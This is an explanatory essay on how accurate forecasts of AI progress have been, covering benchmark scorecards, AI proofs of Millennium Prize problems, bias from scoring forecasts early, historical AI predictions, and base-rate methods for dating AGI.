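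In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of AI progress on the platform Hypermind. The forecasters predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark in mid-2022 would be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score that June was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. The best score on the MMLU benchmark was at the 66th percentile. The community forecast on Metaculus did about as well as his.

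So people could make good forecasts of AI benchmarks in 2022, but the tournament's superforecasters did not, even though at least one participant cited Steinhardt's earlier results as a warning against underestimating progress. In the first round, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH was only 55%, and AI passed that score within a year. They raised their forecasts in the second round, but Steinhardt still ranked them below the tournament's AI experts.

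Steinhardt admits that his success rests on only two questions. His reasoning was also less accurate than his numbers. He had listed possible sources of improvement and expected only some to work, but most did. He had also forgotten that larger models would train on more data. He concluded that forecasters should allow for improvements they have not thought of.

### LEAP's forecasts and Todd's scorecard

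The LEAP surveys give a more recent test. The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared its forecasts with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd, 2026). The table combines his figures with the median expert forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. Annualised revenue is current revenue scaled up to a full year.

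| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
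| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

In programming, the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it just after the survey closed in December 2025. The experts were too pessimistic, but the result is weak evidence of how fast programming ability improved overall because, as a commenter on the institute's article pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, and those four extra problems raised the best score from about 7% to 33%.

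Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also introduces a bias. If someone predicts a three-hour time horizon by December, a result in April can show that the forecast was too slow, but nothing can show that it was too fast until December is over. A scorecard from October therefore includes forecasts that have already proved too slow but misses most of those that will prove too fast. For example, Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but its deadline has not yet passed.

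This bias affects the tournament less. Forecasters predicted 2024 scores on MATH and MMLU, so their forecasts could be too high or too low. But for the Olympiad question they predicted a year, so an early result could only prove wrong those who had expected a later one.

Some forecasts of AI performance were close to right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in a survey on AI in 2025 was a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of the year, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, were also about right. But forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and by 20 points for Cybench, a hacking test.

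This makes the FrontierMath forecasts on LEAP harder to excuse. Todd's 32% for the end of 2026 was lower than the median person in this survey had expected a year earlier, and most LEAP panelists expected less than Todd did. Todd and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. The clearest underestimates were of AI's test performance and company revenue.

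### Mathematics

The most extreme mistakes were about unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered the latest round of the survey that Grace leads. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

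On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Its AI had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that OpenAI had it checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. OpenAI had set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems only a week earlier. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

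On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organizations that work on Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems are still open, including P versus NP.

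The survey's median forecast was about thirty years, but the first of these proofs took 21 months. If the researchers thought a solution was equally likely in each year that began without one, they would still have given it about a 4% chance within 21 months, which is a very poor forecast of something that happened.

Other forecasters expected a solution sooner, but few expected it this soon.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
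|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | AI solves a problem of this rank | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP's median expert | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assists | 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |
| Todd | AI solves one | 7% by December 2027 |

Murphy and colleagues chose the condition that was easiest to meet for LEAP, and both proofs meet it. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters, sets a much stricter condition. Alpöge guided Claude's search, so the Riemann proof probably doesn't count as independent work. How much AI did alone on the Navier-Stokes proof is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using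 AI tools, and that OpenAI began its own work after hearing about theirs. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it became public.

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted that Alpöge's proof had passed formal verification, but said that people still had to reach a rigorous understanding of it. A forecast about the prize money could therefore resolve years later than a forecast about the proof.

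In mathematics, the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas closed quickly. AI scored 94% on FrontierMath in the same month that it settled the Navier-Stokes problem. Todd had expected a larger gap, which was reasonable because benchmark problems are known to have answers that someone can find, while open problems may not.

### Averaging an old trend with a new one

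Todd thinks many of his forecasts were too slow because he averaged two trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would continue. His forecasts were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new one.

A forecast that averages the old and new rates of progress gets worse with time. If an ability used to double once a year and now doubles twice a year, a forecaster who assumes one and a half doublings a year will underestimate it by a factor of two after two years and a factor of four after four years.

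| Years from now | Old trend | Compromise | New trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |

If the new trend holds, the forecast is half the true figure after two years and a quarter of it after four.

Still, averaging doesn't inherently bias forecasts toward slow progress, since the same forecasts would have been too fast if progress had returned to the old trend. When two trends seem equally likely, a number between them can be a sensible single forecast, but a probability distribution should give substantial weight to both. In the example, a forecaster could split most of the probability evenly between values around 4 times and around 16 times after two years, with less around 8 times.

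The evidence for this explanation is mostly Todd's own account. He says he stopped averaging by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. But he also changed how he read benchmark scores at about the same time, so it is hard to know which change helped.

### Reading benchmark scores as a straight line

Todd also mistook equal gains in percentage points for equal progress. He now thinks going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each doubles the score.

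A score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%, but its odds can. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Doubling the odds nearly doubles a low score but adds very little to a high one, because only the hardest problems remain. The table compares a score that gains 2 points at each step with one whose odds double.

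| Step | Gains 2 points | Odds double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% |
| 5 | 12% | 40% |
| 7 | 16% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 95% |

FrontierMath scores followed a similar pattern. They rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, roughly five doublings of the odds in a year. Extending that rate would have given a forecast of about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. The calculation is easy to make in hindsight, and one benchmark isn't enough to prove that the method works in general.

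The LEAP forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro look very slow when converted to odds. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, so the odds would only triple in four years. The benchmark's problems change over time and could get harder, which might justify expecting such slow progress. But many panelists probably just thought that a gain of 19 percentage points sounded like a lot.

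### Anchoring on the AI of today

Forecasters who start from what AI can do now may adjust too little for future progress. For example, some people forecast the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the median of those forecasts, with a full year to go. Forecasts made after the announcement were much higher.

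Good forecasters should raise their forecasts after surprising news, so the jump alone doesn't prove anchoring. But the earlier forecasts left too little room for a surprise. The tournament's superforecasters similarly left too little room when they set their 95th percentile for MATH at 55%.

The MMLU forecasts on Hypermind are better evidence. In 2022 the median forecast for the following June was 72.5%, but Steinhardt thought combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. The forecasters apparently expected a year of research to achieve less than combining public methods already could. One participant suggested that less informed forecasters had anchored on the current scores, which Hypermind plotted. But the same participant recalled that Hypermind had limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may also have kept them from including high scores.

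Companies test models long before they release them, so even forecasters who know the latest public results may be starting from old information. Some of the progress they are trying to predict for the next year may already have happened. The same participant had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof also came from an unreleased model, which was much better at mathematics than the company's public models.

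### Investment and AI's own help

Progress in AI can also cause more progress. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and researchers, and AI can do some of the research itself. If these effects are large, a forecaster who assumes investment and the speed of research will stay the same will expect too little progress. Todd says he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

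Superforecasters' revenue forecasts are consistent with this explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic earned more by July 2026 than superforecasters had expected them to earn by December, so they had more money to spend on better models. But according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks while overestimating growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. If they had simply forgotten that investment would grow, they should have underestimated computing power too.

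AI's own contribution to this progress is even harder to isolate, because none of these scorecards separates progress due to AI's help from progress that human researchers would have made anyway. AI's help may have contributed to the forecasts' errors in 2026, but it can hardly explain why Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated the MATH result in 2022, when AI could do little research.

### Solar power

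Solar power is a useful comparison because people measure its progress in dollars, so a misleading percentage scale can't explain errors in forecasts of its cost. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modeling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

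| Annual fall | Cost after ten years of a system that cost $100 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | $77 |
| 6% (above every projection) | $54 |
| 15% (actual) | $20 |

The modelers called these projections, not forecasts, and used them to explore how the world might meet climate targets, so it would be unfair to score them as predictions. But governments use such models to estimate what climate policy will cost, and overestimating the price of solar power can make a good policy look too expensive. Even the most optimistic model projected a cost far above the actual one.

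Way and colleagues think the models were too pessimistic largely because of limits the modelers added. Many models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling. After five doublings, a $100 panel costs about $33. If a modeler limits how fast companies can install panels, so that production doubles only twice, the panel still costs $64. At that price the model may project fewer installations, which keeps the price high. Many modelers also set a minimum cost, and actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums.

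The modelers set the limits because, without them, a model could add solar power faster than any real society could. But nobody knew where the limits should be, and every limit pushed the results in the same direction. The solar forecasts are much better evidence than anything from AI that forecasters can go wrong by restricting the feedback between progress and investment. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues note in *Are we too pessimistic* that most studies overestimate the cost of renewable energy, and that many models let costs change independently of how much capacity people build. According to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025), solar panels and batteries are still getting cheaper faster than expected.

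Simple extrapolation worked better for the cost of solar power than it could have for MATH. A forecast made in 2010 with Wright's law came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models' projections. Researchers have also tested a probabilistic version of the method by making about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies from various past dates, using only the data available at each date. The forecasts looked up to 20 years ahead, and their errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

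But a forecaster first has to know that a technology is the kind that keeps getting cheaper, and most are not. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, adjusted for inflation, and nuclear power has become more expensive. The usual form of carbon capture has been in commercial use for fifty years without getting cheaper.

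## Where forecasts were too fast, and how general the bias is

Forecasters have also expected too much of technology too soon. For most of AI's history, critics complained that forecasts were too fast, and the most famous failed forecasts are still those that predicted progress too early.

### Thinking machines by 1985

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, announced in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes how much these well-informed researchers expected to change within about ten years. They expected a computer to be world chess champion by then, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997, forty years after the talk.

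Simon (1965), in *The shape of automation for men and management*, forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* counts this as wrong because no machine in 1985 could do all the work a human can, and AI research was then in its second "winter", a period of disappointment and shrinking budgets. As of December 2026, no robot can do a plumber's job, so the forecast is already more than forty years late.

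Simon knew the field as well as anyone, but nobody knew how much work remained. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), the earliest researchers wondered how they could build a machine that thought like a person without knowing how people think, but most expected to get past this problem within a few years. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dartmouth among its five case studies.

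Trend extrapolation can also give dates that are far too early. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output to a general law of accelerating progress. In 1909 Adams predicted that by 2025 at the latest, the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Coal output had been doubling about every ten years. Twelve more doublings over 120 years would have multiplied it by 4,096, but it has grown only about twelvefold since 1900.

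The inventor Ray Kurzweil responds to this kind of failure by arguing that each technology eventually levels off, but a new one takes over and grows faster, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Even if he is right, a forecaster who extends the trend of one technology still has to guess when that technology will level off and whether its successor will be ready.

### Armstrong and Sotala's count

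Famous failed forecasts are a poor sample because people remember the boldest ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to count more systematically, using a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a range he used the midpoint, and for a survey the median answer. These rules are rough. As AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean nearly the same thing.

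The predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The study's most famous finding was that 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones gave dates 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had been made about as far ahead as the others. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

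That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column for how people reached their predictions, where one option was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and five people, including Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post of the same title, and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

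Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what people worked on.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So the groups did differ, though some were very small. AGI researchers might have expected AI sooner because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

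AI Impacts also cleaned the data, removing duplicates and survey results among other things, which left 65 predictions. Six of these were made before 1980, and all six gave a wait for AI shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Early public predictions were therefore probably unusually fast.

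But public predictions come from people who want to make them. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates for human-level AI about a decade later than the public predictions did. In the 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists as had made public predictions. Most of those he surveyed did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so Simon's confidence was probably never typical of the field.

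Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions placed AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a person's age and how long they expected to wait for AI.

The old joke that AI is always twenty years away has more support, but a forecaster who keeps saying "twenty years" is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose an invention that nobody has made yet has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. The correct median forecast in 1960 is therefore twenty years, and it is still twenty years in 2010 if the invention hasn't arrived by then.

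### Driverless cars and radiologists

In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, forecast that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Murphy and colleagues found that by spring 2025 driverless cars still provided well under 1% of American ride-hailing trips. Tesla started a small paid service that summer, with an employee in each car.

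In some places, the cars' ability was much closer to schedule. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so a forecast of "driverless taxis in at least one city by 2021" would have been right. It was harder to expand from one city to all of them, and from most trips to nearly every trip. If a company had 10,000 cars that each made 20 trips a day and completed 99% of them without help, it would have to step in 2,000 times a day. Reducing that to 20 would mean preparing the cars for situations so rare that engineers may hardly ever have seen them.

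The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a similar forecast in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Even a program that reads scans better than a person does not remove the need for radiologists, because reading scans is only part of their job and a hospital also has to decide who is responsible when the software misses a tumor.

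Forecasts like these often go wrong because people see an impressive demonstration and expect widespread use to follow soon. Neither example is good evidence that forecasters overestimate AI's performance on tests that need only a computer.

### Company leaders' forecasts since 2025

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 90% forecast as missed. Amodei did not make clear whose code he meant, and in October 2025 he said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and some other companies. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, but many other programmers adopted it more slowly, so the forecast was much too fast if it meant all the world's code.

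The same scorecard, from September 2026, also lists misses by Musk, who expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the fourth miss. The only one of the five forecasts that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. But the site chooses the most prominent predictions, and five is far too few to estimate how often company leaders are right.

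Todd judges the leaders more kindly, as only a little too optimistic. He thinks someone who took "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. By that rule, the 90% Amodei forecast should have arrived between September 2025 and September 2026, which seems about right for the leading labs but not for programmers in general.

Leaders of AI companies have a reason to exaggerate, because they need investors. But they also see models before anyone else does, so ignoring them would have been a mistake. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

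### Fast progress in a slow economy

Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026 were broadly right. Axios reported in November 2026 that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but this was partly because companies were investing so much in AI. Building a data center adds to GDP whether or not the AI it runs proves useful.

Output per hour is a better sign of what AI contributes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were already doing a large share of the country's work, this growth should be much faster. Todd also saw no large effect on employment in October.

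AI may already be reducing workers' share of income. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The full year could be the first below half since records began in 1929. But the share can fall for many reasons, and most people who forecast AI's effect on employment were thinking of jobs, not workers' share of income.

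The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to rearrange their work. Each step takes time, and better AI speeds up only some of them. Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around electric power, about forty years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

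Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan develop this view further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and on open-ended ones.

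This position concerns AI's effects on society, so AI's recent successes in mathematics do not refute it. The economic figures for 2026 fit it well, but they also fit the view that AI will transform the economy suddenly in 2030. The forecast that the effects will take decades has so far held only over the period that was easiest to get right.

The main reply is that AI research needs very little adoption by outsiders. Hospitals and courts may take twenty years to reorganize, but an AI company can give a new model the same day to its own researchers, who already know how to use it and don't need permission from customers or a regulator. If AI then does enough of the research to speed up its own improvement, its abilities could grow very quickly. OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations is a small example of the difference in speed. It took about a week, but people may need years to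 understand it and decide who gets the prize.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will end in superintelligence. The disagreement seems to depend on whether AI research is more like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, or running a business, where finding out whether an idea was good may take years. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society mostly come from different views of history and technological change, and people who start from the history of electricity will tend to expect the transformation to take decades.

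Even if the reply is right, it supports forecasts of fast progress only in what AI can do inside a few companies. It gives much less reason to expect a jump in GDP in the next year or two, unless AI also finds ways to avoid the delays that factories, regulators and habits cause in its use.

### The problem with counting early

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines biased Todd's scorecard against slow forecasts, and it can distort a tally for many years when the deadlines are distant. Someone who says in 2026 that a technology will not arrive before 2040 can be proved wrong that same year, but can't be proved right until 2040. Someone who says it will arrive by the end of 2026 is proved wrong as soon as the year ends if it hasn't.

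Suppose that at the start of 2026, forecasters say "not before 2040" about a hundred technologies. Two arrive each year until 2040, and the other 72 arrive later or never.

| Count at the end of | Proved wrong | Proved right | Share of settled forecasts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 2032 | 14 | 0 | 100% |
| 2039 | 28 | 72 | 28% |

These forecasters are right 72% of the time, but all of their forecasts that are settled before 2040 are wrong, so anyone who looks only at those will think they are always wrong. Early counts favor fast forecasts with distant dates. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true in 2026 but can't fail until 2040, so a count made before then includes only successes.

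Some striking recent failures should carry less weight, because a forecast of slow progress can be proved wrong long before it could be proved right. AI researchers expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054, and they were wrong by decades. But if someone correctly thinks that some other achievement is thirty years away, we won't be able to confirm it until the 2050s.

For a single event that has not happened yet, the bias runs the other way. All fifteen failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data were too fast, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012 and nobody could yet have failed by predicting it too late. A reader could easily have concluded from that record in 2012 that AI forecasters are always too optimistic, and could just as easily conclude the opposite from the record in mathematics in 2026.

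The best protection against early counting is to choose a set of forecasts in advance and score them all on the same date. The 2022 tournament's MATH and MMLU forecasts were chosen and scored this way, and they were still much too low. So early counting cannot explain all the evidence that people underestimated AI, though it probably makes the bias look more general than it is.

### A million resolved questions

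In a much larger study, published in PNAS in October 2026, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and four colleagues examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract means roughly a 70% chance. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve fields, and their horizons ranged from a few hours to several years.

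Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, summarizes the main result as showing that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that the forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when little information was available. As events approached, forecasters mostly got better at telling which would happen.

According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated that of events involving elections. So across ten years of technology questions, the forecasters expected more to happen than did.

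This is hard to reconcile with a general bias toward slow forecasts, but it does not contradict the errors on AI benchmarks. Platforms usually ask whether a particular event will happen by a deadline, such as whether a company will release a product by June. Many things can delay a release, most of them unrelated to how fast the technology is improving. On a benchmark question, people forecast a score, which dozens of companies and methods could each raise. Forecasters may well overestimate how many products will launch on time while underestimating how fast the technology will improve.

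Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is a weak test. In a sport without draws, half of all teams win, so a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but provide no information. A market that gave one team in each game a 100% chance, and was wrong in 1% of games, would be less well calibrated but far more useful. Decker prefers the Brier score, a measure of error that would be 0.25 for the first market and 0.01 for the second.

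The objection matters less for someone who only wants to know which way forecasts err, because calibration measures this. But good average calibration over a million questions is only weak evidence that forecasts of AGI's date are well calibrated. Most of those questions were about familiar kinds of events that resolved fairly soon, whereas forecasters have no earlier cases of AGI to learn from.

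### How far to correct a forecast

Forecasts of slow progress do not, in general, fail more often than forecasts of fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture. A forecaster should therefore adjust a forecast only for past errors on the same kind of question.

The case for correcting forecasts upward is strongest for AI benchmarks, but the size of the correction is uncertain. The errors are easier to compare when measured in the odds of a correct answer. Hypermind's 2021 forecast for MATH and LEAP's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro were each too low by nearly three doublings of the odds, and Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was too low by about five. But the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right.

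Because the errors range from zero to five doublings of the odds, no fixed correction will work well. Suppose a forecaster's first guess for next year's score is 30%. Doubling the odds once would make it 46%, and doubling them three times would make it 77%. It seems reasonable to move the median to about 46% and leave a substantial chance of a score above 77%. A forecaster who has already extended the recent trend in the odds should probably not raise the median again, since that would correct for the same mistake twice.

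| Kind of question | Past errors | Suggested correction |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on a test a computer can grade | Mostly too slow, by widely varying amounts | Raise the median by about one doubling of the odds for a year ahead, and allow for much higher scores |
| An AI company leader's forecast for the next few months | Somewhat too fast | Multiply the stated wait by one to three |
| Driverless cars and robots in general use | Too fast, often by many years | Start from current use and its measured growth, and ignore impressive demonstrations |
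| AI's effect on GDP or employment within two years | Broadly right so far | None |
| A particular technology event by a deadline, on a prediction platform | Probabilities too high | Lower the probability slightly, using similar past questions on that platform |
| The date of AGI | Early public forecasts too fast; nobody can score later ones yet | Leave the median alone and widen the range in both directions |

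The suggested numbers are rough, and the one for benchmarks comes from only five years of unusually fast progress. Applying it once a score is close to 100% would also be a mistake, because the remaining problems may contain errors and no model can improve much further.

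## Building a probability distribution for the date

Past errors suggest that a forecast of AGI's date should have a wide range, but they don't show how wide, or where its middle should be. A forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often similar things happen, and then look at measured trends. Several theories of how AGI might arrive will usually remain plausible after this, so the forecaster gives each one a weight. Finally, the forecaster compares the result with what other experts expect.

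### Base rates

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. His answer was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise if they had also seen two earlier days, one with a sunrise and one without.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to AGI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much research people had done and that nobody had built AGI. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of another 16 years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

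Davidson thinks this is much too high. The rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which nobody should expect of such an ambitious project. The answer also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each month is an attempt, the chance within the first ten years rises to 99%, and if each attempt lasts two years, it falls to 83%.

His solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. Suppose that chance is 1/*N*, and *n* years have passed without AGI. With the settings Davidson prefers, the chance for the next year is then 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of AGI within the next *k* years is

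*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice is 300, which gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036. With *N* at 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Failure is weak evidence that something is impossible if there was little reason to expect quick success. Davidson points out that anyone whose estimate is much below 5% must have thought, before the research started, that success would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

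To choose *N*, he looked at several reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way. The table shows what a forecaster in 2020 would have concluded from each.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society, upper limit | 1/130 | 8% |
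| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6% |
| Ambitious technologies again, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4% |
| Ambitious technologies again, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.5% |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 20, although both come from the same reference class. Davidson listed 11 successes by scientific fields, and the median success took 75 years. But the list leaves out the fields that failed, and nobody knows how much to allow for them.

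The starting date can matter even more. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the central estimate falls from about 4% to 0.2%, because thousands of years of failure are added. Weighting each year by how much technology advanced in it brings the estimate back up to about 3%.

Davidson also counted attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of by years. His central estimate rose to 8% using research and 15% using computing power, because he expected both to grow fast enough to fit many attempts in before 2036. He then combined these versions, with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%. Other choices he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

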